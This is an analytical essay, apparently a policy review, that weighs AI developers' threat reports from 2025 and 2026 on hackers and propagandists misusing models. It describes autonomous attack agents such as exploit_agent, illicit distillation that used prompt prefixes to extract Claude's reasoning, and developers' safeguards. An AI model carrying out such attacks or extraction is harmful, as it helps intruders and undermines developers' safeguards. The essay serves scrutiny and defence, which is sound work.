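Exploiting software flaws accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted methods of entering a network, and its share of the entry methods Verizon recorded rose from 20% to 31%. Mishcon de Reya reads the rise as support for Anthropic's trend. But Verizon also found that the median organisation had 16 flaws to repair from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 11, and that organisations fully repaired only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. Attackers would have found more unrepaired flaws with or without AI, which could also explain the rise.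 Verizon also had new contributors and collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns, so its mix of cases changed between the two years.

Some of the claims were publicised without their qualifications. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), credits AI with cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Anthropic's data can't support this, because they record which techniques an account used, not how long an attack took. On a web page summarising the report, Verizon printed the median of 15 techniques per actor as "15%".

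### Which data would settle the question

Verizon's 2026 edition can't confirm or refute the rise, because it covers incidents only through October 2025, shortly after the second half of Anthropic's study began. The next edition should cover the year from November 2025. If less skilled attackers are getting further into networks, breach investigators should see more lateral movement by groups that otherwise look amateurish.

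Splunk has compiled five years of data on how often attackers use each ATT&CK technique, which could provide a baseline from before attackers had capable models. But such data can test only part of Anthropic's findings. Cardiet and colleagues note that attackers still mostly use AI on their own machines, where defenders can't observe it. A victim may find malware but be unable to tell whether a model wrote it.

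Anthropic could answer several of the other questions from its own records:

| Question | Data that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the number of dangerous accounts growing? | All cyber bans in each half, by tier, with the number of active users |
| Did better detection cause the rise? | The share among accounts that the detectors of March 2025 would also have caught |
| Did the scoring change? | Both halves scored again by one fixed version of the classifiers, and a sample scored by outsiders who don't know the dates |
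| Did attackers merely switch models? | The same counts from OpenAI and Google, coded in the same way |

The second row would be the most informative, and a developer can prepare for it with little effort. Whenever it improves a detector, it can keep the old one running in the background and record what it flags. The old detector stays the same, so any change in its flags comes from the attackers. Attackers do learn to avoid a detector over time, though, and the record would understate a rise if the most dangerous ones learned fastest. Anthropic probably can't fully reconstruct such a record for the year that Guru and colleagues studied, because it will have deleted most of the conversations that nothing flagged at the time.

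## How developers' judgments of the threat have changed from report to report

Most people learn about AI misuse from the reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish every few months, not from counts like Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. In these reports, analysts judge how the threat is changing, mostly in words rather than numbers. The press covers what each new report announces but seldom compares it with the previous one. Reading a company's reports in order gives a dated record of its judgments, and a reader can ask what evidence changed between one and the next.

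### Google: six assessments in two years

Google's record is the easiest to follow because one team, Google Threat Intelligence Group, has published six assessments since January 2025, each updating the last. In the first, the group found that AI mostly helped attackers do familiar work faster. In November 2025 it reported that this had changed within the past year. Attackers were now deploying malware that used AI and could alter its behaviour while running, which the group called "a new operational phase of AI abuse".

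Sandra Joyce, Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, described the same findings more cautiously in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, writing that attackers were "experimenting with" such malware. A new phase implies that other attackers will follow, while an experiment may end with a single sample. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group again wrote about "productivity gains" and described its examples as "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept".

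Three months later the group described an "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Its new evidence included the zero-day exploit that Google intercepted and some signs of large-scale use. The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits for them. Hackers linked to Russia had padded their malware with harmless model-written code to disguise it. One such program checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in force.

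But in the same May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that attackers, like other users, most commonly used models for research and troubleshooting. It had also seen no breakthrough in propaganda. "Industrial-scale" therefore described the activity of some groups rather than typical misuse.

Google's September 2026 assessment was calmer. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google described "a gradual maturation of tradecraft" and had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. But its most striking case came close to that. An intruder in a company's cloud account used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed their own errors and switched internet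 addresses without human help.

Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published an assessment titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

### exploit_agent

The evidence for that threshold was exploit_agent, the automated attack system mentioned earlier, which Google found on a single exposed server. It worked out flaws from newly announced security fixes, then drafted exploits and ran them.

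The server also held data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and planting web shells, which are small programs that give an intruder control of a web server. Other scripts removed web shells that rival attackers had left. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian.

This is good evidence that somebody built such a system, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were, name the operator or establish that any exploit from the framework led to the stolen data. The operator could have stolen the data by hand with the other scripts. In one comment in the configuration file, quoted by Help Net Security, the project is described as a "pilot". Another, according to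 NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, is an instruction to enter the model keys "here, not in the chat". That sounds like a chatbot's advice to its user, so a model may have helped write the file.

Calling the framework's work "discovery" also overstates its difficulty. It used flaws that the software's maker had already fixed, known as n-days, to attack websites that had not installed the fix. NTN24 reports Google's explanation that models do well at this because the attacker can concentrate on a few sources, such as two versions of the code, the release notes and published research, whereas finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader search.

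"Without a human in the loop" also needs a definition. Somebody set up exploit_agent, gave it keys and presumably decided which applications it should watch, but nobody had to act between the announcement of a fix and the attack. In the September case, the agents scanned for weaknesses and corrected their mistakes without anyone having to act. Both systems ran unattended for part of an attack, so the change from "not yet observed" to "for the first time" depended partly on which steps Google counted.

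TechRadar then exaggerated the claim in its headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Google's analysts had reported a first in their own experience, and only for one stage of an attack. An earlier candidate for the first fully autonomous attack is JadePuffer, from July 2026, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) lists as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself.

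JadePuffer came two months before Google wrote that it had not yet observed a fully autonomous pipeline. Google may have defined the term more strictly, or it may have had no case of its own, and not having observed one does not rule out that some existed. For example, if Google's analysts had examined 400 intrusions by September and found none that were autonomous, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 0.75% of all intrusions were autonomous. If they could recognise just one autonomous attack in five, that limit would rise to about 3.7%.

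### OpenAI: new tools, old playbooks

OpenAI began drawing general conclusions in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), which offered an "initial set of trends" from more than 20 disrupted operations. A year later, having disrupted over 40 networks, OpenAI judged that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) summarised the finding as attackers adding AI to their existing tools rather than designing new workflows around it.

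In its February 2026 report, OpenAI kept that judgment and made it more precise, noting that actors typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. It also described a pattern common to the scams it had disrupted, in which the scammer makes contact (the "ping"), arouses a strong emotion such as love, greed or fear (the "zing"), and then takes the money (the "sting"). Scammers used ChatGPT to help with the messages at each stage, but OpenAI thought their success depended a good deal on how they reached people, for instance through targeted advertisements. It added that its evidence was too fragmentary to compare the scams reliably.

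OpenAI then moved to narrower publications:

- In June 2026 it described the two groups of Chinese accounts that posted about data centres and tariffs.
- In early August it reported on scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, the subject of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.
- Later that month it exposed a Russian operation that promoted a fake "sovereignty" index, as described by Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.
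- In October it reported on the Russian "Dark Clark" and the Iranian journalists who did not exist.
- In November, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it wrote about illicit distillation, in which people harvest a model's answers in bulk to train another model.

Narrow reports can go into more detail and come out sooner, but it is harder to trace a trend across them. These five reports concern propaganda, scams and copying, so they do little to update OpenAI's October 2025 assessment of hackers.

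OpenAI's judgment about propaganda has become better supported. CoinGape reports that, across 30 influence operations, those that got their material into established media tended to reach larger audiences than those that stayed on social networks. "Dark Clark", the highest-rated operation, fits this pattern. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write their internal reports. Their use of a front organisation with unwitting staff, an old tactic, seems to have helped the operation more than the model did.

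### Anthropic: skill as a poor guide

Anthropic's judgment has changed the most. In November 2025 it described one group, GTG-1002, that had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Ten months later it wrote that this way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals, and concluded that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. In most of the cases it described then, AI carried out or coordinated the attacks.

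Anthropic published its most notable cases, not typical ones, which weakens some of its claims more than others. Its claim about "most of the operations" means little, because heavy use of AI helps make a case notable. Its claim about every class of actor is less affected, because it needs only one good example of each class. The report includes a suspected Russian state group, extortionists and a politically motivated hacker.

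The claim about skill is harder to support with examples. Anthropic writes that even a year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. This is a judgment about what people could have done without AI, and the report gives no comparison group. The claim could also be true even if people make the important decisions, and in the cases Anthropic describes, they still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

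### Do the three companies disagree?

Timing explains part of the apparent conflict between OpenAI's view that attackers gained no new capability and Anthropic's view that lone operators can now run large campaigns. OpenAI published its view in October 2025. Happe and colleagues, who study AI tools for testing computer defences, date a marked improvement in models' hacking skills to around November 2025. Success rates for one research tool, cochise, were reportedly 16 to 25 times higher with the newer models. Both companies may therefore have been right when they published.

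Another part is that the companies look at different evidence.

| Evidence | Who relies on it most | What it shows well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | OpenAI and Anthropic | What attackers ask for, and how much of the work the model does | Whether the attack succeeded, and work done with other models |
| Investigations of break-ins | Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm | How intruders got in and what they took | Models that attackers used on their own machines |
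| Exposed servers | Google, in the case of exploit_agent | The attacker's complete set of tools | Careful operators, and how common such tools are |

Judgments can differ within a single company. Google Threat Intelligence Group described 2025 as the start of a new phase, while Mandiant, also part of Google, did not consider it the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Mandiant traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. The two statements are compatible because a few new malicious programs are enough to mark a new phase, but they would account for very few of the break-ins that Mandiant's customers suffer.

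Mandiant's wording also makes AI easy to overlook. If an employee types a password into a fake sign-in page, the cause counts as a human failure whether a person or a model wrote the page. The same applies when exploit_agent attacks an unpatched server. Incident responders record the weakness that let the intruder in, and attackers who use AI mostly exploit the same weaknesses as before.

Exposed servers give the fullest picture of an attacker's methods, but finding one depends on luck and how hard analysts search. In September Google had described another exposed server, which displayed more than 23,800 stolen keys and passwords on a dashboard. One such discovery can change the headline of a quarterly report even if the number of attackers stays the same. A rise in the share of Mandiant's cases that involve AI agents would be better evidence of a trend.

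After allowing for differences in dates and sources, one disagreement remains between OpenAI and Anthropic, over how much AI helps less skilled attackers. OpenAI's October 2025 cases involved people who already had some malware and wanted help with it, while Anthropic's include a single person who broke into at least 14 organisations. Neither company has published what happened to all the unskilled people who tried, so their reports don't show how often beginners succeed.

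### Speed and scale, or new methods?

Developers broadly agree that attackers' methods are mostly not new. Even in its November 2026 report, Google wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that attackers still used stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that "for the most part, attackers aren't using new groundbreaking methods". Happe and colleagues reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that threat actors use models to speed up their work, but rarely for novel attacks.

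Old methods can do more damage when they are faster. Suppose that every two weeks, half of the organisations still using a faulty program install the fix. An attacker who needs 28 days to write an exploit finds 25% of them still vulnerable, while one who needs four days finds 82%. Cutting the time to one day raises the share only to 95%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from cutting the time from weeks to a few days, and going from days to minutes adds much less, at least for this kind of attack.

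Attackers are already at that point with some flaws. TechRadar, citing the security company GreyNoise, reports that a campaign against the print management program PaperCut began four days after the flaws became public and reached hundreds of organisations. The attacker had probably used AI to build the exploits and the list of targets.

Scale may therefore matter more now, because a framework like exploit_agent can study every fix for every popular application, while a person can study only a few a week. The best measure would be the share of newly repaired flaws that attackers exploit within a week, tracked over time.

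Google has published related figures, but they are difficult to interpret. Disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, and then to 22 in August. If exploits appeared independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 400 months. Such a month would be less surprising in practice, because one group may use several exploits in a single campaign. The figures also don't show which exploits were written with AI's help. Disclosures can rise because honest researchers use AI too, and Anthropic claimed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws.

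Some of the volume is worthless to attackers as well. After the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work, probably written by models, appeared online. They would have inflated any count of published exploits, and security teams still had to test each one while looking for real attacks.

In May Google saw no breakthrough in the use of models for propaganda. By November it was highly confident that influence operators used models routinely, and it had found a contractor who was building a platform to run more than 100,000 fake accounts. The judgment about routine use may well be right, but it isn't evidence that anyone believes the propaganda.

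### Who gains from these reports

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, a commentary by the market research firm Forrester, says of AI companies' threat reports, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." Businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they don't trust it, and a report on a disrupted attack lets the developer show that it noticed, intervened and improved its defences. But Forrester warns against dismissing the reports, since only the companies that run the models can see attackers using them. It thinks security teams that call everything hype will miss real warnings.

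Forrester has its own interest, because it sells advice to those security teams. It recommends that they use the reports as "ammo" when asking for bigger budgets. An alarming report can therefore suit the company that publishes it, the consultant who interprets it and the manager who takes it to the board, and none of them has much reason to check it for exaggeration.

The companies' incentives don't all point the same way, however:

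- Google sells security products. In the article that quotes him, Hultquist says that companies "will have to embrace agentic defence", and Google suggests its own Gemini models as part of the answer. It gains if customers believe that attacks have become too fast for people to handle.
- OpenAI benefits from the view that its models give attackers nothing new, since that weakens the case for restricting them.
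- Anthropic has built its reputation on warning about AI, so severe cases support its message, provided that it also catches them.

Each company's main conclusion is roughly what you would expect from its incentives. The conclusions may still be right, but statements that go against a company's interests deserve more weight. For example, Mandiant, which sells help against new threats, said that old failures caused most breaches in 2025, and Google reported that the Android malware PROMPTSPY used Google's own Gemini model.

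A company's interests can also affect which cases it chooses to write about. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres and to a related network that attacked OpenAI itself. It rated the activity in the lowest impact category, but argued that the case mattered because data centres are a foundation of American technological leadership. It also compared the case with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth mining companies. The comparison is reasonable, but OpenAI depends on data centres, and a reader could come away thinking that opposition to them is largely foreign, although OpenAI called the debate legitimate.

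The biggest gap in the record comes from companies that publish nothing. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products. The organisation campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so it has a reason to favour this comparison, but anyone can check whether a company publishes. Chinese companies may still investigate misuse and report it privately to their government.

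Some developers publish nothing about the misuse of their models, which distorts the trends that other developers report. The FBI found that attackers using the ARTEX framework mostly connected it to Chinese models. If attackers are moving to models whose developers don't report misuse, American companies could report a stable or falling threat while the actual threat grows.

Outside scholars can correct for this only in part. When Happe and colleagues concluded that novel attacks are rare, they relied on the companies' own reports, so their agreement with the companies isn't independent confirmation. The independent evidence comes from laboratory tests, which show what an attacker could do with the best models. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Evidence of how many attackers use models this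 way still comes mainly from the companies. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published in February 2026 under Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using AI, but left open whether it would help attackers or defenders more.

### What a testable claim would state in advance

In November 2026 Google also predicted that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months, or between mid-February and mid-May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. A forecast with a date is more useful than another statement that the threat is "evolving", but this one would be hard to prove wrong. If "sophisticated" has no definition, Google could decide afterwards that almost any case qualifies, and JadePuffer might have qualified before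 the forecast.

The table compares it with a version that could fail. The figures in the right-hand column are only illustrations.

| | Google's forecast as reported | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks emerge | Agents go from the first scan of a network to stealing data from it, with no instruction from a person in between |
| Evidence | Not specified | Logs from the victim or the attacker that cover every stage |
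| Where to look | Anywhere | Break-ins that Mandiant investigates |
| How many | At least one | At least 2% of those break-ins |
| Deadline | Three to six months | 16 May 2027 |
| Probability | "Expects" | 70% |

The number matters because a single case would satisfy "at least one". If Mandiant investigated 300 break-ins by the deadline, 2% would be six cases, which one careless operator with an exposed server could not produce alone. Counting only Mandiant's investigations also keeps the method the same from one period to the next. The count would exclude attacks on organisations that never call Mandiant, but it would do so in both periods.

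Google would also have to say how it will treat doubtful cases, in which the logs are incomplete and a person may have stepped in. It could publish totals with and without them. If the forecast came true only when they were included, readers would know that the result depended on the analysts' judgment.

The other companies' claims would need different tests. OpenAI could predict that fewer than 5% of the hacking groups it bans in 2027 will have done something with its models that they could not do with public tools, and ask outside specialists to judge each case. Anthropic could predict how many of the intrusions it confirms will come from people it had graded as unskilled. It would need to grade them before it knew whether they had succeeded, because an analyst who already knows that somebody broke into 14 organisations will find it hard to grade that person as a beginner.

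## What strategic findings lead to: safeguards, access rules and public policy

Strategic findings have an effect only when somebody uses them to change a safeguard, a rule about who may use a model, or a law. These decisions usually have several causes, and the people making them can easily credit an analysis that merely came out at the right time. The claim that a finding led to a decision is more convincing if the decision came after the finding, matches it in detail, and would be hard to explain without it.

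### Safeguards after the study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues say their study of 832 banned accounts, together with "other analyses", led to changes in Anthropic's defences. Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the riskiest actors and widened its probes to cover the techniques associated with high risk scores. It was also developing ways to detect attacks run by AI agents, which have no entry in ATT&CK, and had begun talks with MITRE about adding them.

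The link is strongest for the probes. The study identified lateral movement and password theft as signs of a dangerous account, so one would expect a developer who read it to build probes for those activities. A developer that only counted requests would probably have aimed its detectors at malware instead.

The link is weaker for the work on agents. The 832 accounts could not have revealed the gap in ATT&CK by themselves, because the coding left out automation. Anthropic knew about the gap mainly from one case, GTG-1002, and had already announced better classifiers when it published that case in November 2025. This change may owe more to a single investigation than to the trend study. The talks with MITRE won't change anyone's defences until MITRE adds an entry.

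### Measures that probably had other causes

Guru and colleagues list three more measures under the same heading as ways Anthropic is using its findings, but each measure more likely has another explanation.

- Real-time blocking stops prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, before the model answers. Anthropic introduced it on its most capable models, which suggests that it was responding to what those models can do. The study covered the misuse of models that were generally available at the time.
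- The Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals keep using Claude for work that could serve either attack or defence. It addresses a problem that blocking creates for legitimate users, and the study had no data on legitimate users.
- Project Glasswing examines the hacking abilities of Anthropic's strongest model before the public can use it. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, traces it to the developers' own alarm at what the model could do. Anthropic started it in the spring, before it published the study.

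The largest access decision of that summer also had no visible connection to the study. On 12 June, nine days after Guru and colleagues published, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over one narrow method of bypassing the safeguards. According to Hersman, the government and the company had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along. Anthropic restored access on 30 June.

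### Before-and-after measurements

Guru and colleagues publish no figures on how well the new classifiers and probes work. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Google DeepMind had used findings about hackers and propagandists who used Gemini in late 2025 to strengthen both its classifiers and the model itself, but it also gave no figures on how often Gemini had helped such people before and after the change.

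A developer could measure how much a new safeguard hinders attackers by introducing it gradually. Suppose it switches on new probes for a randomly chosen half of its accounts for a month, and investigators later identify 200 malicious accounts in each half. If 120 attackers without the probes finished their task, and 80 attackers with them did, the probes cut the success rate from 60% to 40%, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The investigators would have to find the malicious accounts without relying on the new probes, or they would count more of them in the protected half. The other half would go without the protection for a month, which is hard to justify if the harm is severe.

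The closest thing to a published comparison of stronger and weaker safeguards involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that trades abroad as Z.ai. Its researchers tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model by collecting its answers. Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Their switch within a short time is good evidence that the stronger safeguards worked, but it is also evidence of displacement, since the researchers carried on elsewhere. Fable got these safeguards because it was more capable, so the trend study probably didn't lead to them, although they are the best-documented success.

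### Illicit distillation

Zhipu's project was an example of illicit distillation, the form of misuse in which developers' findings have had the clearest effect on governments.

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers a large number of questions, and a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the questions and answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes illicit when someone covertly collects the answers of another company's model in bulk, against its terms of use. The reasoning trace, the model's step-by-step working, is the most valuable part to collect because a student trained on it can learn the method as well as the answer. Developers therefore usually show users only a summary of the trace.

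A model trained on another model's answers may not need many examples. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper in which researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model made by Alibaba. The number of exchanges a company harvests is therefore a better measure of its access than of how much it gained from them.

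Anthropic presents illicit distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Its safeguards do not carry over to the student model, and in its own research, students became more capable in dangerous areas such as biology even when the exchanges they were trained on contained little about those areas. Anthropic has not published the details of that research, and it has a commercial interest in the issue because it would lose customers to a cheap copy whether or not the copy was dangerous.

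#### What the developers reported

Three companies described the problem in February 2026, in different terms. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, and did not single out any country. One attempt used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language. Google's systems recognised it in real time.

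Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to members of the House committee on China about the Chinese company DeepSeek's continuing attempts to distil American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic based the attribution on IP addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

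Anthropic ended the post by calling on policymakers to act. It also argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it had long supported.

#### The Alibaba case

Anthropic's largest case concerns Alibaba. Operators affiliated with the company added a fixed instruction to each request, making Claude write its reasoning into the answer, then turned the answers into training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic says this data went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The operators also used Claude for research on model design. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second one.

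In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It says it has high confidence in its attributions to Chinese companies, but it does not publish the evidence connecting the accounts to Alibaba.

The September figure is far above the one Anthropic gave US senators in June. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic wrote to the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the exchanges in the September total took place in the last eight weeks of the period, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or the number it gave them was much too low.

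Totals for different companies are also hard to compare, because Anthropic observed them for different lengths of time.

| Company | Period observed | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
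| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

By total, Moonshot looks almost twice as active as DeepSeek. By daily average, DeepSeek was more than three times as active as Moonshot.

Moonshot and DeepSeek generated part of this traffic by secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. The forwarded requests included login details for a Russian government database.

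#### What governments did

The American government responded to the February disclosures within about two months. On 23 April the White House science office issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify the companies responsible, publish a list of them and consider sanctions.

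There is good evidence that the companies' findings led to the memo. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to Silicon Valley's complaints. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic executives told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation from China. Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxies", a figure similar to Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts. But the memo names no companies, and the government said it had its own information.

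The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, thought the memo did not go far enough. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific ways to hold the perpetrators accountable and for policy on the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, gave more detail. It accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models, probably with their government's knowledge. Two days later, Anthropic named seven companies, including all of these except StepFun. The agencies also described the distillation of models made by Google, OpenAI and xAI, so they had more than Anthropic's evidence, but readers can't tell whether the rest came from other developers or from the agencies' own intelligence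 collection.

The advisory also contains at least one mistake. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong.

The agencies also make a disputed claim that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in July. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models but not Fable.

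The agencies advised developers to look for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits. They also suggested secretly worsening the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ways to do this, including less detailed reasoning and a silent switch to a weaker model. Distillers who don't know they have been detected have no reason to open new accounts. But mistakes would be hard to correct, because a legitimate customer with heavy automated use would get worse answers without learning why, while a wrongly banned customer could at least complain.

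The government has threatened harsher measures but has been slow to take them. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to those on it, would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put nobody on the list for distillation. A Commerce Department rule of 19 November requires licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. The rule makes it harder for those companies to train large models, but it concerns chips and could easily have followed from existing policy, so its link to the distillation reports is weak.

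#### Did the response work?

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) comes closest to measuring results. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One anonymous person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

This is weak evidence, since large models are often late and the source did not say how much of the delay the safeguards caused. But it fits Anthropic's account that Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning traces and grade its own models' answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by the journalist Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects anti-distillation measures to affect updates to existing models first, and limits on computing power to affect the next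 generation.

If the safeguards did cause the delay, the developers deserve most of the credit. Anthropic had seen distillers change the text that precedes Claude's reasoning to make Claude reveal that reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a feature that stops new API accounts from doing this. This is the clearest link between a finding and a safeguard in Anthropic's reports, because the feature blocks a technique that investigators had observed. But the finding came from investigating particular campaigns rather than from analyzing trends.

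Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington called the September accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry.

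### What the law requires developers to report

The distillation reports were voluntary, as were the reports of almost all the cases in earlier sections. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but these laws cover little of the misuse that investigators find.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require harm that has already happened. Of these, the one most likely to apply to a user's misuse covers catastrophes, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer.

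Few of the cases described so far would qualify. The hacktivist GTG-50029 broke into at least 14 organisations but physically injured no one, and nothing published suggests damage near a billion dollars. GTG-1002 would probably not have qualified either. A developer that banned a user for describing gun violence, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge case, would not have to tell anyone under these laws.

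When an incident qualifies, California gives the developer 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena point out that the reports need little more than the date and a short summary.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, whether the AI caused them directly or indirectly. The theft of party members' data by GTG-50029 might therefore count, although it is debatable whether a model indirectly caused a breach that a hacker chose to commit. A voluntary code of practice, which developers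 can sign to help show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the kind of harm.

These laws also require developers to assess the risks of using their models internally before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers a common format for such reports. But none of the laws requires developers to publish how many accounts they investigated or banned for hacking, or how those numbers changed, which readers of Anthropic's trend study needed to know. California will publish yearly summaries of reported incidents, but the reporting threshold is so high that the summaries may contain very little.

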